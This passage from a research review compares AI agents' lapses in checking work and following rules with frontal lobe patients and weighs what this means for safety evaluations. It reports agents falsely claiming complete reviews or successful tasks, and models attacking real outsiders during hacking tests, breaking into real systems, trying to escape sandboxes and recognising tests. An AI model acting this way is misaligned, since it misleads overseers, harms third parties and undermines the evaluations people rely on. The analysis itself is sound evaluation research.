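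More reasoning did not consistently reduce this leniency, which seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models. But Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency, or none, when they replaced the model's work with another author's. Tsui also inserted errors that the model had not made, so that test may have missed the effect. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It found that models noticed alterations to their own reasoning about as well as alterations to another model's, and they had made neither set of alterations themselves. Reasoning models may therefore be lenient only about choices they made themselves, and don't seem to be generally bad at noticing errors in their own work.

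### Noticing an error and repairing it

Tsui's measure requires a model to notice an error and repair it, so it can't show which step failed. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured the two steps separately in Google's Gemma 3. The model answered 7,227 general knowledge questions and got 75.5% right. It then saw each answer again, said whether it was correct, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

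Suppose the model starts with 100 wrong answers. It rejects 32 and changes 31 of those. A changed answer is right about 28 to 40% of the time, so this corrects 9 to 12. It also changes about 18 of the 68 wrong answers it had accepted, which corrects another 5 to 7 and leaves more than 80 still wrong.

The model's stated confidence helped predict which errors it would notice, but not which it would correct. General knowledge questions are a hard test of a model's ability to correct errors, since a model that never learned a fact can't work it out by thinking again.

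Models can also fail to correct their answers to reasoning problems, which ought to be easier to repair. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five models answer questions, then review their answers and change them if they wished. On multiple-choice maths problems, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. When the task was to guess a reviewer's score from a film review, people's second guesses were better than their first, but every model's were worse. The strongest model had little room to improve on the maths, because it got 94.8% right the first time. The five models are also fairly old, although two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

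Tao and colleagues also told models which of their answers were wrong. Some models then did better than if they had picked new answers at random, and others did worse. Whether noticing errors or correcting them was the main obstacle depended on the model.

Models trained to reason at length write a lot of what looks like checking. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of these checks left the first answer unchanged. That includes right answers, which a good check should leave alone, so the figure isn't as bad as it sounds. More worryingly, the paper also found that models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

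A model's written reasoning is also an unreliable guide to which errors it has detected. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports tests that inserted errors into models' reasoning about school maths problems. Models from the R1 family gave the right final answer in 55 to 78% of cases while leaving the error in their reasoning. They openly corrected it less than 6% of the time. They may have detected the error without mentioning it, or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem afresh. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors, and from 81.9% on a harder set of problems.

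Developers can also train models directly to check their own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) rewarded a model for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting the final version.

### Declaring a task finished

People often decide whether to look further based on an agent's final report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing system. All the files fitted in each model's context. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it.

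Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. The share of incomplete runs with one of these misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

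The agents had both the request and a record of their own actions available, so they may have failed to compare the two, like Luria's patient. But an agent might also make the comparison and then report something other than what it found. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, in which case the problem would be honesty more than checking. Their scoring deliberately ignores intent, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so false claims will probably be less frequent in easier work.

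Yang and colleagues found that 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. They also sorted 339 false or unsupported claims that agents had admitted to when challenged, and 69% of these overstated success.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer service agents said with what was in the company's simulated database. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent told the customer it had succeeded. Because agents usually succeed at these tasks, such false claims occurred in about one in ten of all conversations. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. Having someone else check may discourage false claims, but telecom support also differs from booking flights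 in other ways.

Agents that control robots make the same mistake. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), OpenAI's Astra claimed success in three of its 20 failed attempts (15%), and Claude Opus did so in 27% or 34% of its own, depending on the setup. Some agents make the opposite error. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports that one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never said so in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around.

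An agent can express doubt if it gives a probability of success instead of just claiming to have succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, running on the same model as the one that did the work, estimate the chance of success at several points in 100 difficult programming tasks. The last three columns below give the chance that a successful attempt got a higher estimate than a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

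| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | Separation before the work | Separation after the work | Separation after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

These agents' estimates predicted success poorly, as did the confidence ratings of Fleming's patients. The agents' estimates were also far too high on average. Seeing the finished patch seemed to make their estimates slightly less informative, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The reviewing agents could read the code but not run it, so agents that can run tests may judge better.

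Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether the patch was correct, lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell equally for good and bad patches, so the model was more cautious but no better at telling them apart. With the other two models, confidence fell more for bad patches, although that too could be chance.

### Missing checks in whole tasks

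Software work requires more than code that runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). The 18 tasks came from two open-source projects and had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and judged that none was ready to use.

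Four of the 15 solutions had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The agent seems to have done the hardest part and left easier parts undone, much as some frontal lobe patients do. But four solutions is a small sample, and the review can't show whether the agent forgot these requirements, never learned the projects' standards, or checked its work badly. LeadDev reports a similar gap in a later METR study, in which project maintainers would reject between half and two thirds of AI solutions that had passed automated tests, depending on the model.

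For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read through failed runs from seven systems in which several agents work together, and sorted the causes into a list of failure types that is now widely used. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that, of these types, agents stopped too early in 6.2% of failures, skipped or cut short their checks in 8.2%, and checked wrongly in 9.1%.

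Poor checking accounts for more of the failures in some recent work on command-line tasks. According to *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), agents trusted a few easy tests of their own in 29.5% of failed runs and stopped without any check in 12.9%. In 3.3%, they saw tests fail and explained the failures away. *CLI-Universe* (2026) attributes most failures of the leading models to poor checking, while a smaller model more often got stuck during the work itself.

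These shares are hard to interpret, because any agent that hands in faulty work has also failed to catch the fault. As with the forgotten bread, whoever sorts the failures has to decide whether to count the original mistake or the missed check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that failures labelled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin. In one, the checker approved an invented fact. In another, it repeated a wrong decision because it had the same information as the agent that first made it. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) has separate categories for agents that never recheck and agents that detect a problem but do nothing about it.

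### Who is supposed to check

An experiment that changes who is responsible for checking can show more than a list of failures can. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, on the same tasks, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

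The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Even with everyone else discharged, that would cost $1,445 per patient. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, enough for half the cases, so the agents had to choose between the two goals.

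Teams generally caught fewer cases than single agents. The difference was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two other Claude models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, helped with most models. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager.

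To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test. Agents in teams also more often ignored a problem or treated it as someone else's job. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than an ordinary team, before and after the researchers adjusted for the first three behaviours.

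| Arrangement | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Testing, discovering and fixing account for 84% of the single agent's advantage and 76% of the lead's. The document hardly affected these behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues think it made agents more cautious instead.

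The adjustment doesn't prove that the missing checks caused the harm, since runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models. Because the goals conflicted, a team that missed sepsis cases may have chosen to save money rather than overlooked an error.

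Still, a model that checks when it works alone but not in a team hasn't lost the ability to check. Teams in which every programmer had an instruction to fix safety problems also did worse than those with a single lead. Khullar's models judged the same patch better when it was presented as someone else's work. These failures seem to depend more on who checks and how the work is presented to them than on any general deficit.

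Assignment can't fully explain the missing checks, though. In Smyth and colleagues' study, agents that reviewed files alone had nobody else to leave the checking to, yet they often skipped files and reported a complete review. Agents required to delegate part of the review were more likely to open every file, but in the Claude models, the incomplete reviews that remained were even more likely to be misleading.

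## Whether stronger AI models keep better track of their subgoals

Frontal lobe patients do worse on the Hotel test than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. The equivalent question for AI is whether models with the same general ability differ in how well they keep track of subgoals. A weak model can miss a requirement because it can't do the arithmetic or misreads a file, and a stronger model will make fewer mistakes of that kind. If models also miss requirements for reasons other than weak general ability, general progress may not fix the problem.

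To test whether stronger models keep better track of their subgoals, researchers need a measure of general ability, a separate measure of subgoal tracking, and enough models to compare the two measures.

### A general factor for models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. To extract a general factor, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put all the columns on the same scale. They then look for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This sum, called the first principal component, serves as the general factor. If every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation, its share of the variation in scores is:

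share = (1 + (number of benchmarks − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of benchmarks

With five unrelated benchmarks the share is only 20%. With five that correlate .71 it is 77%.

Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, programming and science. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60%. The models' figure is high partly because they came out at different times and newer ones are better at almost everything. Similarly, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 5 to 15, because all three increase with age. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the models' figure fell to 77%.

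The share also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a share of 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, used a different selection and put the share at about half, which is within the human range.

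The reason the scores correlate is as unclear for models as it was for Spearman and Thomson's schoolchildren and adults. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may help with everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Agentic tasks usually have many subgoals, so there may be an ability to handle subgoals that the general factor doesn't measure.

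The general factor may also be the wrong thing to adjust for. Krakauer cites Ilić and Gignac, who concluded that benchmarks mostly measure achievement, which is closer to crystallised than to fluid intelligence. Adjusting for the general factor might be like comparing patients with healthy people who have the same WAIS score, which can hide a large loss of fluid intelligence. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on a picture version of Raven's puzzles had almost no correlation with average benchmark scores (.09). The picture-puzzle scores correlated .87 with scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles, but only six models had taken both tests.

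Removing a general factor from the same benchmarks used to compute it tends to make the remaining scores correlate negatively. When Krakauer did this with the five benchmarks, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor had masked. But the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark must be below it on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −1/4. A search for a leftover deficit in subgoal tracking should therefore use a general factor computed from other tests.

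### Correlating safety tests with the general factor

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, did this for safety benchmarks. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. From 12 capability benchmarks they computed a general factor that accounted for 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by this factor and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. On every safety benchmark a higher score meant safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models behaved less safely.

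| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | .81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

The first two correlations are as high as those between capability benchmarks, which averaged .68. The other two benchmarks measure what a model tends to do. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability and scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this for any test without measuring it. The pattern resembles that of EVR, who reasoned well about moral problems and managed his own life badly. The evidence for it in AI comes from two behavioural benchmarks and from models released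 in 2024 or earlier, many of them from the same few families. Even if the 26 models were independent, the true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could be anywhere from about −.1 to −.75.

How researchers score a test can determine its result. Ren and colleagues used two measures of how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. The Brier score, which also improves when a model is right more often, correlated .96 with accuracy. The other, which measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, correlated .20. Agent tests have the same problem. The share of tasks in which an agent meets every requirement depends partly on its ability to meet them, so that share will rise with capability even if the agent neglects as many requirements as before.

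Later results fit the distinction between ability and behaviour. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's puzzles, a card-sorting test and a search task that requires keeping track of boxes. The models' average scores on these tests correlated .86 with their average benchmark scores, so more capable models also tend to do better on tests psychologists use for executive function. In Menon and colleagues' trading experiments, by contrast, success at following the right instruction predicted drift poorly.

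### Longer tasks

Agents now finish far more long tasks, which is the best reason to expect the gap to close. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese article about the index, reports that a typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% in its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2.

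A client may reject a project because of a single missing requirement, so a small improvement in meeting each requirement can greatly increase the share of projects that succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that every project has 20 requirements and that an agent has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. A rise in project success from 2.5% to 41.3% would then correspond to a rise in requirements met from 83% to 96%. The agent's failure rate per requirement would have fallen by about three quarters, though it would still fail most projects.

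These figures don't show whether agents got better at remembering requirements or at carrying them out. Part of the improvement came from outside the model. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the client's brief point by point, and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. According to 新智元, the index's developers believe this helped agents turn extra spending into better work. The top agent, based on Claude Fable 5, also had $150 to spend per project, while the others had $50, because its model costs more to run.

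OpenAI's own research tasks show a similar trend. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed 46% of three-hour tasks and 35% of six-hour tasks. If a six-hour task were just two three-hour tasks in a row, they should have completed only 21% (0.46 squared). Length therefore seems to hinder agents less than it would if they steadily lost track of what they were doing, although researchers may also choose easier kinds of work when they hand over a long task. On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a person did not predict how hard it was for agents.

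### Reasons to think a gap remains

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness, or how fully a model uses its abilities, and found that it did not closely follow capability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were the best builders but were not among the most goal-directed models. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a tower of blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model.

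But the study compared goal-directedness with skill at the block tasks, not with a general factor, and it included only eight models. With so few, researchers would usually miss a true correlation of .5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored highest, were also among the newest models in the study. So the results don't rule out a moderate tendency for goal-directedness to improve with capability, and they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

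In OpenAI's more recent *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from a frontal lobe patient, who might solve the hard technical problem and then fail to keep watch. The success rates don't separate lack of ability from neglect, so the agents may have lacked the skill for the coding tasks.

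Human help is also hard to interpret. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That count would include both reminders about forgotten requirements and corrections to wrong calculations. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index of general capability, so even the highest general capability is not yet enough for this kind of work.

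Smyth and colleagues' file reviews are better evidence of a lasting gap. Agents based on 2026 models often left files unopened, and opening a file takes almost no skill, so a lack of capability can't explain this, although a habit of finishing quickly might.

Stronger models clearly complete more of what people ask of them, but it is not yet known whether they also neglect fewer of the requirements they are able to meet. A good test would be to take many models released within a few months of each other, confirm that each can meet every requirement separately, and then check whether general capability predicts how many requirements a model leaves out when it is given the whole task.

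### The missing prefrontal cortex

In the position paper *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) compare language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who in their account keep their language and knowledge but "categorically fail at multi-step planning and goal execution". They liken the model to the rear part of the cortex and argue that training it on more data will not produce the missing prefrontal part. They propose that developers instead build a separate executive layer, running on the user's own device, to break up goals, manage memory, choose tools and detect errors.

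Frontal lobe patients differ greatly from one another. On average they do worse on the Hotel test but don't fail it completely, and many have also lost fluid intelligence. It is therefore misleading to describe them as people who have lost all executive function and nothing else.

The claim about models has problems too. Tsui greatly reduced one small model's blind spot for its own errors through training, without adding a separate layer. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested hardly drifted under pressure that had affected older ones. Tian and colleagues are mainly sceptical of the initial training that gives a model its general knowledge, so later training like Tsui's doesn't directly contradict them, but it does show that a separate layer isn't the only remedy.

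An added layer can still help, as the reviewing agent in the Remote Labor Index seems to have done. That reviewer was also an AI agent, so it would not have supplied the ability to check work if language models lacked it. It more likely gave the system an occasion to use an ability it already had, much as the tones did for Manly's patients.

Tian and colleagues also call for an artificial version of the anterior cingulate cortex to detect errors. The human evidence for this part of the analogy is weak. Modirrousta and Fellows studied patients whose damage centred on that area, and these patients corrected about as many of their errors as healthy people did, though the corrections came later.

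The arguments for running the layer on the user's device are mainly speed and access to local data. Tian and colleagues estimate that contacting a remote server adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to each step, or 10 to 50 seconds over a typical task of 50 to 100 steps. That delay would annoy someone waiting for a voice assistant, but it can't explain why an agent ignores a rule that is already in its context.

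### Where the comparison with patients fails

Researchers can use a patient's reading ability to estimate how well the patient's healthy brain worked before the lesion. A language model may lose track of a subgoal because it never learned to do better or because its training rewarded it for stopping early, but usually not because it lost an ability it once had.

Models also have no matched healthy controls. Roca and colleagues could compare patients with healthy volunteers of similar age and estimated premorbid IQ. Two models with the same capability score may differ in training data, size and tools, and neither can serve as a healthy baseline for the other. Everitt and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each model's performance on a whole task with its own performance on the parts.

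People are not an obvious control group either. Haznitrama and colleagues tested 11 people on the same tasks as the models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly did worse on the versions that people found hard, and their correlations with people (.72 and .79) were similar to those between one person and another. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was close to zero or negative.

A test may also measure something different in a model than in a person. In *Artificial Neuropsychology*, Vazquez (2023) gave early GPT models the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle that psychologists use to test planning. The models found the best solution every time, but the puzzle was probably in their training data. On a disguised version with changed rules, GPT-4 scored .61 for solution quality, while five programmers averaged .94.

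People and models also differ in their memory limits. In Haznitrama and colleagues' search task, a person or model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People scored .90 from memory and .98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the task, while models struggle to use information they already have.

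That may be partly a problem of vision. Adding a written description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from .63 to .99 in one comparison, and the best models did as well as people or better when the task was entirely in text. The card-sorting results look more like a problem of control. When the weaker models worked from pictures, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or returned to one the feedback had already ruled out. Misread cards could still account for some of these errors.

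### Executive functions in DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such abilities without assuming that models are built like brains. It divides cognition into ten faculties and defines each by what a system can do. One of them, executive functions, includes setting and maintaining goals, planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks.

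Much of what a shopper needs to come home with everything on her list falls under other faculties. Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop is prospective memory, which the framework places under memory. Noticing and correcting errors fall under metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking. Solving unfamiliar puzzles, the core of fluid intelligence, falls under problem solving. The framework therefore has no single score for keeping track of subgoals, which fits the evidence from patients that losing track of them can have several causes.

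The framework compares a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and reports the percentage of them it outperforms on each faculty. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and only 30% at executive functions. Those scores would show an uneven profile, but because the framework doesn't subtract general ability, which Roca and colleagues did, they wouldn't show whether the weaker score is lower than the system's general ability would predict. Burnell and colleagues have given only hypothetical profiles so far.

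They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools and any other models it calls. An agent with a separate reviewer would then get credit for the errors the reviewer catches. This is reasonable if people will use the two together, but the results reveal less about the model itself. Tian and colleagues' executive layer would also be tested as part of the system, so the framework could show whether adding the layer helps, but not whether the model was missing something without it.

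Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, and leave the second for other work, though they consider it important. This makes goal neglect difficult to assess with their approach, because someone who ignores the plus sign in the letter-monitoring task but follows it once the experimenter asks about it has the ability and doesn't use it. An agent instructed to look for errors in a test could get full marks for error monitoring, even if it never looks for them without being told.

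## What this implies for AI safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do harm, or whether it tends to break the limits people set for it. Developers and governments use the results to decide whether to release a model and how much to let it do unsupervised. The findings on patients and agents suggest an argument for caution about those results:

1. An agent can be competent and able to state a rule, and still break it in a long, open task.
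2. Many safety evaluations are short or highly structured, or draw attention to the rule they test.
3. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the agent will keep to the rule in unsupervised work.

Mental capacity interviews have the same weakness, since a patient can describe a sensible plan and then not carry it out. The argument fails if agents rarely break rules they know, or if evaluations are broader than assumed here.

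### Knowing that an action is harmful

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model had to find a piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, so the model was not simply breaking a stated rule.

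In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could tell that it was attacking a real person. They took a summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information, all indicating that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise. They then gave the model each version and either let it continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns or asked it about the owner, so it had the same information in both cases.

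With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run. Of the six other models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the owner was real, just three models showed a clear difference between what they said and what they did.

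The researchers then added a section to the summary headed DO NOT ATTACK. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they find concerning. But the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas 16 facts about the victim had stopped none. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can recognise harm and go ahead anyway, but weaker evidence that it will ignore an explicit rule.

A rule can also lose its effect within a few steps, as Anthropic showed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had given the models access. The instructions also did not say which systems were part of the exercise, so the incidents themselves are not clear cases of goal neglect.

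The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the message, and in 40% when three turns did.

The message was only three turns back, so compaction had not removed it, and the model was clearly able to follow it. The failure is close to goal neglect, although the model may have found a reason not to follow the rule instead of losing track of it. It also differs from the letter-monitoring task, where people had trouble starting to follow the rule but rarely lapsed afterwards.

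### How long and open the evaluations are

Some evaluations are already very long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes capability tests that simulate an attack with many steps.

Tests of whether a model respects limits have been shorter than Mythos 5's run in the Anthropic incident. After its own incident, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often models would attack outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the median full-length run lasted 146 to 196 turns, depending on the model, which is about a tenth as long as Mythos 5's run. Anthropic says it saw no warning of such serious behaviour in its checks before release. Those checks had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and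 gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The company is now adding runs of thousands of turns and tasks that are impossible as set.

Long test runs are also hard to fit into release schedules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before it let agents based on an earlier model work widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The longest runs in the incidents lasted more than a day, so a 24-hour review can't include even one run of that length.

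Evaluators are already working on this problem, so a general complaint about short tests is going out of date. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, for example, describes a way to simulate how models behave when they do research inside AI companies. However, the serious failures came to light in long runs after shorter checks had missed them. This fits the argument, but length may not have been the reason, since these runs also had real internet access and no safeguards against hacking.

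There is a simple reason to expect length to matter. If an agent has the same small chance of breaking a rule at every step, then:

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − chance per step)^(number of steps)

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of a violation at each step, a 50-step test would reveal one about 5% of the time, and a run of 1,881 steps about 85% of the time. These figures assume that steps are independent, but in real runs an agent that has started on a harmful plan tends to continue it. Violations may therefore cluster in a few runs, and evaluators need many long runs to find them.

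An evaluation can also draw attention to a rule without mentioning it, if the model works out that someone is testing its obedience. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. But the possibility of such a test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and much more often in the newer models' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is better behaviour and how much is better recognition of tests.

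Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% its reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as made up. It might behave better on the real internet. The same scenarios could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another look more dangerous.

### How much a pass should count

The value of a pass depends on how many unreliable agents would also pass:

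odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of reliable agents ÷ pass rate of unreliable agents)

Suppose half of all agents are reliable, meaning they would follow a certain rule when working unsupervised. If a short test passes 95% of the reliable agents and 80% of the unreliable ones, an agent that passes has a 54% chance of being reliable, up from 50%. A failure is more informative, since it lowers the chance to 20%. If only 30% of the unreliable agents passed, a pass would raise the chance to 76%.

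These pass rates are invented. To find the real ones, researchers would have to compare agents' test results with their later behaviour at work, as psychologists do when they check whether a test predicts daily life. A more lifelike test won't necessarily predict that behaviour better. In Suchy's study of older adults, the standard executive tests predicted performance on chores at home better than the more lifelike Modified Six Elements Test did.

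The rates also vary between tests that sound alike. Claude Mythos 5.1 took at least one severely harmful action in 33% of runs in Anthropic's own simulated hacking exercises, but it tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs in AISI's scenarios. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, including faking an identity, and designed its scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Neither figure estimates how often the model would do harm in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity, so serious incidents do seem to be rare.

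Another objection is that a patient's brain damage is fairly stable, while a model changes with every release and every new set of tools. In one series of tests, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 never did. A single training decision can cause such changes. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic dropped some training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

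Evaluators should not assume that a model's pass or failure on one of these tests will hold for later releases, which are not always better. In UK AISI's scenarios, the share of runs with an attempted delivery rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations of this kind as still at an early stage.

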